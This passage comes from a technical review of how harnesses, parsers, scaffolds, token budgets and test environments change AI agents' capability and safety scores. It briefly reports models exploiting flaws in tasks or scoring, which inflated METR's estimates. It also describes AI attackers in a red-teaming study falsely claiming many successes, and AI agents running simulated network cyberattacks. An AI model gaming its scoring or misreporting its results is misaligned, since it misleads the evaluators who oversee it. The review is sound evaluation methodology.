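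The failures also depended on context. Ronacher could not reproduce them with a fresh request to edit a file, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20 per cent of the time. A format check that sends each model a single short request would have missed the problem.

Repair becomes dangerous when the harness has to guess. Suppose a model is writing a call to delete `/backups/2019` but hits its output limit after `/backups`. A repair routine that adds the missing quotation mark and brackets would produce a valid call to delete all of `/backups`. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, which describes a harness for coding agents, gives a less drastic case. A model tries to replace text that occurs several times in a file. Replacing every match may damage the code, so the harness returns an error requesting more surrounding text.

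If the harness treats an unreadable call as a final answer, the log may show no error. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, point out that the server then reports success and an empty list of calls, just as it would if the model had not tried to call a tool. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. On simple Python calls, the same weights scored 0.00 with the settings documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family and 0.96 with settings made for the Coder model.

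The settings consisted of a template that formats the prompt and a parser that reads the reply. Replacing either one alone recovered none of 200 first calls, while replacing both recovered 196. Each part worked as designed, but the two had to match each other and the model.

Wang and Sang then tried 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent reads and changes a shop's records. With the mismatched settings, the harness executed no calls, although 789 of the model's turns contained something shaped like one. With matching settings it executed 636. The number of tasks solved rose only from 7 to 10, too small a change to rule out chance. The 7 were presumably tasks where leaving the records alone was correct. In a propensity test where the safe outcome is an unchanged database, the same broken agent would get a perfect score. (A harness can miss an order to stop as well, as with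 an abort command in one of the 2026 incidents described later.)

The last option is to end the run and leave it out of the results, which is harmless only if the lost runs resemble the others. When Abrahamsson and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini through one provider, they lost 22 of 50 runs because the model put several JSON objects into one reply. Its agents read each other's entries in 7 of the remaining 28 runs, or 25 per cent. The rate across all 50 runs could have been from 14 to 58 per cent, depending on the lost runs.

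*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) shows that the outputs a parser rejects can be more or less accurate than those it accepts. Its strict parser rejected 58.3 per cent of one model's true-or-false verdicts, mostly because the model had added a paragraph of reasoning. A relaxed parser rejected 1.9 per cent. With the relaxed parser, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 72.6 per cent on claims that a negation had made false, but fell from 79.1 to 71.5 per cent on claims that stayed true, because the strict parser had been filtering out wrong answers on those claims.

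### The same weights on different servers

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, and each provider chooses its own serving software. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K2 models, received complaints about their tool calls and built a test for providers, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends each provider 4,000 requests and records how many replies the provider flags as tool calls, and how many of those calls fit the tool description. It also measures how often the provider and Moonshot's own service agree on whether to make a call, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. These are some of the results for one version, Kimi K2 0905, from November 2025:

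| Service | Flagged as tool calls | Valid | Share valid | Agreement with Moonshot (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84% | 51% |

The model's output is partly random, so repeated runs on Moonshot's service matched each other only 84 per cent of the time on average. Agreement of 80 per cent is therefore close to the highest that can be expected.

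The share of valid calls can mislead on its own because it leaves out calls that the server fails to recognise. Every call that Groq flagged was valid, but Groq flagged fewer calls than Moonshot did, and often on different requests. In a forum thread, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, Groq told users that it had changed its parser to detect more failed attempts and return an error so that their software could retry. This helps users, but it also pushes the share of valid calls towards 100 per cent whatever the model writes.

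vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one provider gap to its causes. vLLM is open-source software for running models, and its first attempt at the test produced 218 valid calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's service. Most of the loss happened before the model wrote anything. vLLM had dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model carried on the conversation in plain text. In other requests, vLLM turned an empty message into a list, which put stray symbols in the prompt.

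The parser also caused some of the losses. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, but it sometimes wrote `search:2` when earlier messages used a different identifier style. vLLM's parser looked for the full stop and discarded valid calls that lacked it. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting old identifiers before passing them to the model.

With the fixes, vLLM reached the 1,007 valid calls in the table. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that appeared earlier in a conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents the model from writing such calls. The 100 per cent in Moonshot's row therefore measures the model and that component together, and an evaluator who credits it to the weights alone would overrate them. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI warns that trust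 in open models will collapse if users cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or in how a provider runs it.

### Edit formats and native calls

Coding agents face a second format problem because an argument of the edit tool has to describe a change to a file. OpenAI's Codex requires a patch that follows strict rules, while Claude Code requires the exact old text and its replacement. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the security researcher Can Bölük added his own format, which gives each line a short tag so the model can cite the tag instead of copying the line.

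He tested 16 models on 180 tasks, three times each. The patch format was the worst for nearly every model, and 50.7 per cent of Grok 4's patches failed. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7 per cent with patches and 68.3 per cent after the switch. Grok 4 Fast's output shrank by 61 per cent because it no longer used tokens on failed edits. That reduction would matter in any test with a token limit.

These tasks probably exaggerate the effect. Bölük planted small faults in real files, such as a missing check, and told the model what was wrong, so much of the difficulty was in making the edit. He also designed the format that did best. But the result fits with *Bridging intent and execution*, which reports that GPT models do worse without their patch format, while Grok 4.20 makes fewer mistakes with separate tools for viewing and editing. A benchmark with one edit tool for all models favours models that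 were trained on a similar one.

Results differ on whether models do better with native or prompted tool calls. In *MCPVerse* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 62.4 to 15.1 when the tool descriptions moved into the prompt, and the model often made up tool results. With fewer tools available, the same change lowered its score from 62.3 to 35.6, while DeepSeek-V3.1 lost less than two points and Qwen3-235B gained almost five. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) let models choose tools in plain language and found accuracy 18.4 percentage points higher than with structured calls, averaged over 10 models and 6,400 trials. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points and closed ones 10.6.

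A model's training probably explains part of this, and the task matters too. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models on BFCL with both prompted and native tool calls, and reported the better result for each model. GPT-5 nano did better with prompted calls on simple tasks and with native calls on long ones. The raw results suggest this was because it often solved easy sums without the tool, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

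The interface can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked six open models questions about molecules in five different wordings, with tools that return the answer. On one question, Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly under four wordings, but under the fifth it started counting atoms in prose and ran out of tokens. With plain-text calls, the accuracy gap between two models typically varied by 17 percentage points across wordings, compared with 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's answer. When they tried native calling on three model families, they no longer detected any increase in this sensitivity on the molecule questions.

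Teaching a model the expected output format can make it seem better at the task itself. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, added instructions on the expected JSON to a prompt for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its BFCL score rose by 20.3 points. When they rescored both sets of outputs, with and without the instructions, and counted `function_name` the same as `name`, the gain became a loss of 9.0 points. The instructions had taught the model the right key but made it worse at choosing functions or arguments. Example-based instructions appeared to lower the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 11.7 points, but rescoring reduced that drop to 1.0.

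### Preventing bad calls during generation

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing an invalid call in the first place. At each step the model assigns a probability $p(x)$ to every possible next token $x$. The software works out the set $G$ of tokens that the format allows at that point, and the model's output comes from

$$p'(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in G} p(y)} & \text{if } x \in G,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

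With constrained decoding, if an edit may contain only the old and new text, the model has to close the object after writing both and cannot add a field called `requireUnique`. When Ronacher switched on strict mode, Anthropic's version of constrained decoding, the invented fields disappeared in his runs. Moonshot AI advises every provider of Kimi K2 to use constrained decoding.

Strict mode can also improve results on the task itself. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B programming problems and a tool for running tests. On 22 of 100 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to be writing. Strict mode eliminated these calls and raised the number of problems solved from 44 to 61.

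Enforcing a format has drawbacks. Anthropic limits how complex tool descriptions can be in strict mode, and requests that exceed the limits fail. Wang and Sang cite Tam and colleagues (2024), who found that format restrictions can harm reasoning. Enforcing a format also doesn't prevent wrong actions, since a well-formed call can still delete the wrong folder.

The main drawback of constraining output in propensity tests is that it changes what the model writes, whereas a better parser changes only how the harness reads it. If the model can name only permitted tools, the test can't show whether it would have tried others. Some servers also have a setting that requires a tool call on every turn. This setting is useful for checking that a model and parser work together, but it is unsuitable for measuring restraint because the model can't refuse.

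### Reading the raw output

An evaluator who finds no calls in the log needs to see the text the model produced before the parser processed it.

| What the raw text contains | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A complete call with the wrong keys or tags, or with prose around it | Format failure | Run the same text through another parser |
| A call that breaks off | The output limit | Look up the recorded reason for stopping |
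| A well-formed call to the wrong tool | Confusion or lack of skill | Try a clearer tool description |
| A statement that the model won't do it | Refusal | Send a harmless request that needs the same tool |
| A correct answer with no call | The model didn't need the tool | Score the answer separately |
| Text that carries on the user's message | A broken prompt | Inspect the full prompt sent to the model |

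Running saved model output through a second parser takes little work and often shows whether the first parser was at fault. Garware and Zisad did this in *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) with 50 outputs from a small model that labels security logs. With the second parser, measured accuracy on the type of threat rose from 0 to 76 per cent, while accuracy on severity, which both parsers could read, stayed at 58 per cent. The model's output was the same both times, so the first parser had caused the zero score.

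Wang and Sang checked five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder this way. Under the mismatched settings, the server reported zero calls for every size. A pattern search of the raw text found output that looked like a tool call in 0 of 100 replies from the smallest model, then 4, 21, 36 and 80 as size increased. The server's count was therefore accurate for the smallest model but badly wrong for the largest. The search also makes mistakes. When people checked 40 of its hits, 36 were real calls.

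Raw output doesn't always show whether the model is at fault. In vLLM's first test, the output was fluent prose with no attempt at a call, so a reader might reasonably have attributed the missing call to Kimi K2 itself. The fault was visible only in the prompt. An outside evaluator of a closed model may see neither the final prompt nor the raw output, because the provider's server builds the prompt and parses any calls before returning them.

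## How much do scaffolds change capability and safety scores?

A scaffold can change a model's score even when the parser reads every call correctly. Its author makes six main choices:

| Choice | How it can raise a score | How it can lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can find out or do more | A long list of tools fills the context and invites wrong choices |
| Context compaction (replacing a long history with a shorter version) | Long runs fit into the context | The short version omits something the model needs |
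| Planning and delegation | A hard task becomes several easier ones | A helper sees only its own part of the task |
| Retries | The model recovers from errors | Repeated failures use up the budget |
| Token budget | A high limit leaves room for long tasks and second tries | A low limit cuts off runs that would have succeeded |
| Stopping rule | The agent keeps working until its tests pass | The agent stops too early, or submits a wrong answer |

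Some developers have changed one part of the scaffold and kept the same model. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw its success rate rise from 80 to 100 per cent. In another of their cases, adding a search helper raised several models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, by about 2 percentage points. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 does better on simulated computer networks when the scaffold compacts the conversation, so a test without compaction would understate its ability.

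### The score as a sum

A simple model splits the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ into four parts:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all the models and scaffolds compared. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's own average lies above or below $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_s$ is the same for the scaffold. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is how far the score for this pairing lies above or below $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s$. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, adds a term for variation between repeated runs.

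Suppose two models have these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain loop | Planning scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| Model B | 44 | 66 | 55 |
| Average | 47 | 61 | 54 |

The overall average score is 54. Model A's effect is −1 and model B's is +1, while the plain loop's effect is −7 and the planning scaffold's is +7. Adding these effects to the average gives model A an expected score of $54 - 1 - 7 = 46$ in the plain loop. It actually scores 50, so the interaction is +4. The interaction is −4 for model B in the plain loop, −4 for model A in the planning scaffold, and +4 for model B in the planning scaffold.

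Model B's lead over model A is twice its model effect, minus twice the interaction in the plain loop and plus twice the interaction in the planning scaffold. B therefore trails by 6 points in the plain loop ($2 - 8 = -6$) and leads by 10 in the planning scaffold ($2 + 8 = 10$). In a two-by-two table, the ranking reverses like this whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect. The scaffold effect does not change the ranking because it adds the same amount to both models' scores.

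The scaffold effect does distort comparisons when each developer tests its model in a different scaffold. If model A's developer reports 56 and model B's reports 44, model A's 12-point lead comes from its scaffold, which adds 14 points more than model B's. In the same scaffold, model B would lead by 2 points.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested three open-source coding-agent scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line jobs such as fixing bugs and building software. They ran each scaffold with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, under nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit. With Qwen, Goose solved 48 per cent of the tasks, while OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK each solved 50 per cent. With MiniMax, Goose solved 38 per cent and the other two each solved 46 per cent.

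The pass rates therefore differ by 0 to 8 points, but 50 tasks are too few to show that the scaffold has little effect. The 95 per cent interval for the 8-point gap is 0 to 18 points.

The difference in token use looks far larger. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, some 40 times as many. Part of this gap may come from how the tokens were counted. Goose's figure is roughly 750 tokens per turn, against 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent normally resends its instructions and history to the model on every turn, and 750 tokens leaves little room for them. Vats and Golev used each scaffold's own count and listed differences in accounting among the possible causes.

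The scaffolds also failed in different ways. By the paper's classification, OpenHands-SDK accepted a wrong solution in 14 of its 100 runs, and the other two never did. OpenCode ran out of time more often than Goose with both models.

*How good is your harness?* statistically estimates how much models and harnesses each contribute to differences in agents' scores on the related Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that picking the best harness improves scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. The top entry on the leaderboard owes its position partly to luck. According to *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, the differences between 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring entries are within noise when the 89 tasks are treated as a sample of possible tasks. However, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026)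 found that the gaps between harnesses were well above the reported standard errors for most of the relevant entries. It also concludes that agents still need a model that plans and codes well.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger gaps than Vats and Golev did. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant can answer only by browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 questions from its two easier levels, with three attempts at each question, and completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. He used three scaffolds:

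- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls;
- planner-actor-rater, in which the model plans, acts and reviews its progress in three separate roles;
- plan-first, in which the model writes a plan without tools and a fresh prompt then carries it out.

On the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault that affected only the Anthropic models. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

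The gap isn't purely due to the structure of the loop, because the ReAct agent also had different tools: a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86 per cent on the harder level with plan-first and 75 per cent with planner-actor-rater. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse with plan-first on the easier level, scoring only 23 per cent. Structure alone can therefore shift a score by 10 points or more, and which structure scores higher depends on the model.

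Starace's results also include a ranking reversal like the one in the invented table. With ReAct on the harder level, Gemini scored about 69 per cent and Opus 56. With planner-actor-rater, Opus scored 84 and Gemini 75. (Counting the spoiled runs as failures would probably leave Gemini ahead in both.)

Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier level, without the spoiled runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold did shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with no steady decline. These results call for some caution because all five models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, and an external planning step may help a model less if it already plans before it acts.

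*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four harnesses with four models and collected 52,168 runs over six benchmarks, including some runs of reference systems and stress tests. The best harness varied with the model and the benchmark. The paper calculated $\gamma_{ms}$ for the share of runs that ended normally with something to grade, right or wrong. Its sign changed from one benchmark to the next, so a pairing that does unexpectedly well on one set of tasks may do unexpectedly badly on another. OpenCode, the most expensive scaffold in Vats and Golev's test, came first overall in this study.

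### Larger token budgets

An evaluator can raise a score without redesigning the scaffold, simply by letting the agent run for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. The gains followed a logarithmic pattern,

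$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens}),$$

in which each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount, $b$. AISI saw no plateau. OpenAI cites this result and concludes that a score which is still rising at the largest budget describes performance at that budget, not the limit of the model's ability.

In another set of cyber tasks, AISI found that agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI notes elsewhere that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits, so a low limit can hide progress between generations.

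A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes an AISI analysis of 289 software and cyber tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. If a week is 40 working hours, these round numbers imply that doubling the length of a task more than triples the tokens it needs. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and the log records them as failures. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and do little when feedback is late or missing.

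### Does the harness matter more than the model?

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that it often does, at least on long tasks and among models of similar ability. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. They ran each model twice with a minimal harness and twice with a full one that added compaction, retries and checks.

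Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the three models differed by only 2.5 to 5 points within any one harness. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model did. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses.

But the ratio of 7.8 depends on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard, and they built the harnesses to differ. That is a fair test of their restricted claim, and they don't present the ratio as universal. The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of them depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

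Other comparisons have different results. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports nearly equal effects on Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that fixes the prompt, budget and grader. The table gives the spread in percentage points.

| Comparison | Changing the scaffold | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three coding agents, Terminal-Bench Pro | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Minimal to full harness, SWE-bench Verified | 8.5 to 13 | 2.5 to 5 |
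| Claw-SWE-Bench | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Three scaffolds, GAIA, easier level | 4 to 23 | 62 (plan-first scaffold) |

The 62 points in the last row separate GPT-5.5 from Haiku, a much smaller model. Tuning the scaffold doesn't close gaps that large. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automatic search for better harnesses, which reached 76.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6 per cent with Haiku 4.5. Both results beat most hand-built harnesses for the same model, but the two models were still 39 points apart. In AISI's larger network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 attack steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, both with a budget of 10 million tokens. So the harness can matter more than the model when similar models run in very different harnesses, but this isn't true of agents in general.

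Much of the disagreement about the size of scaffold effects also comes from which scaffolds are compared. Vats and Golev compared three finished coding products and gave them almost the same instructions, so small differences in pass rate are unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68 to 34 per cent on a small set of coding tasks when a general-purpose scaffold replaced a specialised one.

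A slow scaffold can score poorly because of a time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re replaced OpenAI's Codex with another scaffold, Terminus 2, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the same model. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task closed the gap. The size of the scaffold effect a study reports can therefore depend heavily on its time limit.

Averaging across models can also hide a scaffold's effect. If a scaffold helps one model and harms another by the same amount, its average effect is zero. Two studies of safety and security found this pattern.

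### Safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether safety scores from plain question-and-answer tests still hold when the same model works inside a scaffold. The October 2026 version analyses 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. Most of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Gemini or were empty.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, took four benchmarks. These cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with three simple tools. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviewed the model's initial answer. The third was "map-reduce", in which one call splits the question into parts, separate calls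 answer them, and a final call combines the results.

On average, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the critic and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. Only the map-reduce drop of 7.3 points exceeded the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

Much of that drop seems to come from lost information. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually left out the answer options. In a sample of recorded calls, option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. The final call still had the full question, but it had to choose an option using answers from workers, most of which had not received the options.

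Gringras then restored the options to every worker's prompt and ran five models on 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
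| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Longer reasoning does not explain the drop. On a similar set of questions, asking the models to reason at length without splitting the task changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

In the February version, Gringras called the part of the loss that the options did not recover a "genuine" effect on alignment, and put it at 11 to 60 per cent of the drop. The October version withdraws that split, because adding the options also changes the workers' prompts in other ways. The October reading is better, and the experiment gives no direct evidence that splitting a task makes a model's values worse. A company that runs map-reduce could still get worse answers from it, since a real pipeline can also drop details of a user's request.

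The paper reports that the scaffold explains only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1 per cent for the benchmark. The 0.5 per cent figure is nearly the same finding as the 7.3-point drop, expressed in different units. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary a great deal whatever the scaffold, and a 7-point drop in one of four conditions can account for only about half a per cent of that variation. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some tests are much harder than others.

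The reassuring result for ReAct is also weak evidence about agents that take many actions. The scaffold called the model again only if the model had used a tool, and in about three quarters of the recorded runs the model used none. In most runs, the model therefore gave a single answer, much as it did without a scaffold.

The averages also hide opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the overall score by 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The critic had almost no average effect, but it cut accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. Accuracy rose slightly on questions where the passage lacked the answer and the correct response was to say so. An evaluator who looked only at this second kind of question would have concluded that the critic made the models safer.

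### Two harnesses for the same attackers

The security company Lasso tested for scaffold effects in red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Five models attacked simulated applications in fields such as finance and healthcare. Each model ran in two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, with the same instructions and the same single tool for contacting the target. Each model attempted 20 missions five times in each harness, for a total of 1,000 attacks.

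*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports almost the same average success rate in two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals in both but succeeded at different kinds of attack in each. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude Agent SDK.

Kimi's result reflects a compatibility fault, like the mismatched parsers described earlier, and has little to do with its skill as an attacker. The Claude Agent SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so the other models needed a translation layer. Kimi's attacks lasted 14.3 turns on average in deepagents but only one turn through the translation layer. An evaluator who had used only the Claude Agent SDK would have rated Kimi as nearly harmless. A smaller fault affected GPT-5.4 in deepagents, where a content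 filter blocked about 20 of its attacks. The filter blocked none from the Claude Agent SDK on the same missions, apparently because the two harnesses format their requests differently.

The attackers also often misjudged whether they had succeeded. They claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Lasso Security puts the self-reported success rate at about 42 per cent and the true rate at 25 per cent. (These percentages match the counts only if about 720 of the 1,000 attacks were self-graded.) In both harnesses, the attackers claimed between 1.5 and nearly 2 times as many successes as they achieved. A scaffold that stops when the model declares success would have ended many attacks too early, and a grader that relied on those declarations would have overstated the danger.

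### The elicitation gap and danger thresholds

The difference between a model's score in one set-up and the score it could reach in the best one is called the elicitation gap:

$$G_{ms} = \max_{s'} y_{ms'} - y_{ms}$$

The maximum covers every scaffold and budget a capable user could reasonably put together. Evaluators can't test them all, so the true gap is at least as large as the one they measure.

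In Starace's figures for the harder GAIA questions, ReAct trailed by at least 28 points with Opus 4.7 and at least 17 with Gemini. An evaluator who used only ReAct would have underestimated both models, especially Opus.

The gap has not obviously shrunk as models have improved. Starace cites a 2025 forecast that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62 per cent with more, a difference of 29 points. That is almost the same as Opus 4.7's gap on GAIA, though the comparison is rough because the tests are different.

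Gaps of this size matter when a developer or government uses a test to decide whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a model would need extra safeguards at a score of 60, and an evaluator measures 40 using one scaffold and one budget. With an elicitation gap of 20 points, the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't need those safeguards. Several of the gaps above are larger than 20 points.

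Some invented probabilities show how weak the evidence can be. Before the test, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model has the dangerous capability or lacks it. A model without the capability always scores low. A model with it scores low 40 per cent of the time, because the scaffold doesn't suit it or the budget is too small. After one low score, the chance that the model has the capability is

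$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29.$$

Low scores in three scaffolds with independent faults would bring it down to about 6 per cent. Real scaffolds often share faults, such as the same token limit, and then the second and third tests add much less evidence. The evaluator learns more by changing whatever is most likely limiting the model. This means raising the token limit if most runs reach it, or using a harness that supports the model's format if the model stops after one turn, as Kimi did.

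A reassuring result can also become outdated within months. In AISI's tests of models released up to February 2026, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in the larger network attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts. The later result came from a new model, not a new scaffold, but a threshold decision has to allow for both kinds of change.

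High scores are stronger evidence, but they need checking for cheating. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4. METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model on tasks of different lengths, and at first it seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks or their scoring.

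## What kinds of test environment are there, and what does each leave out?

Suppose an office agent has to email a quarterly summary to an outside consultant. The shared folder also holds a confidential list of clients, and the agent writes a call to `send_email` with that list attached. The parser reads the call correctly, and no permission check stops it. The effect of the call then depends on what the evaluator has connected to the tool.

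Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sort test environments into five levels of fidelity. In slightly different words, they are:

| Environment | What answers the call | State kept | Cost | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded log | Nothing: the log already contains the email, or the run stops there | Only the recorded text | Very low once logs exist | None, unless the logs contain private data |
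| LLM-simulated tool | A second language model, which writes a plausible reply | The conversation so far | One extra model call per tool call | Almost none |
| Scripted tool | Code written for the test, often a line that returns "sent" | Whatever the author programmed | Programming and checking each tool | Almost none |
| Real software in a container | A real mail server that delivers to a mailbox inside the test | Mailboxes, files and logs | Set-up and computing time | Small while the isolation holds |
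| Live system | The real mail service | Everything, including what the consultant now knows | Accounts, supervision and clean-up | A stranger receives the file |

Li and colleagues classified 40 benchmarks and placed 34 in the middle level, which they call "sandboxed" and which mostly means scripted tools. Four use containers, one uses an LLM simulator and one is live.

### Recorded logs

In tests that use a recorded log, the model being tested usually takes no action. R-Judge, which Li and colleagues list alongside their 40 benchmarks, gives a model the record of another agent's run to judge whether the run was unsafe. In the email case, the model would read that an agent had attached the client list and judge whether this was a mistake. GPT-4o judged about 74 per cent of R-Judge's 569 records correctly, and most other models did little better than chance.

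A correct answer is weak evidence that the model would itself leave the file out. Li and colleagues also describe SafePro, a benchmark of professional tasks, which found that some models could identify what was unsafe but did not apply that knowledge when they acted.

An evaluator can also cut the log just before the email and let the model write the next step. This measures an attempted action, but the log contains a reply only to the original agent's call. If the model instead searches the folder for a newer summary, there are no search results to give it, and the test has to stop or continue in another kind of environment.

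### Tools simulated by a language model

ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, pioneered the use of a language model to play the part of the tools. It used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. In a system of this kind, the email call goes through five steps:

1. The harness writes a prompt for the simulator, with the description of `send_email`, the background of the scenario, the earlier calls and replies, and the new call.
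2. The simulator writes what the tool might return, such as "Message sent, 1 attachment".
3. The harness gives that text to the agent as the result.
4. The agent chooses its next step, and the harness adds the exchange to the history.
5. After the run, a judge (usually another language model) reads the transcript and scores it.

A real mail server computes a reply $o_t$ and a new state $s'_t$ from its current state $s_t$ and the call $a_t$. The simulator has no mailbox at any point, only the history $h_t$. It has to infer from that history what the mailbox would contain and what the call would change, then write a reply that fits.

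If the agent deletes the client list early in the run and tries to attach it ten steps later, a simulator that fails to account for the deletion will report the file as sent. The simulator may also report success when the agent misspells the file's name. Results can also be too convenient. A search for "clients" might return one file with exactly the data the scenario is about, while a search of a real folder might return nine versions and a permission error.

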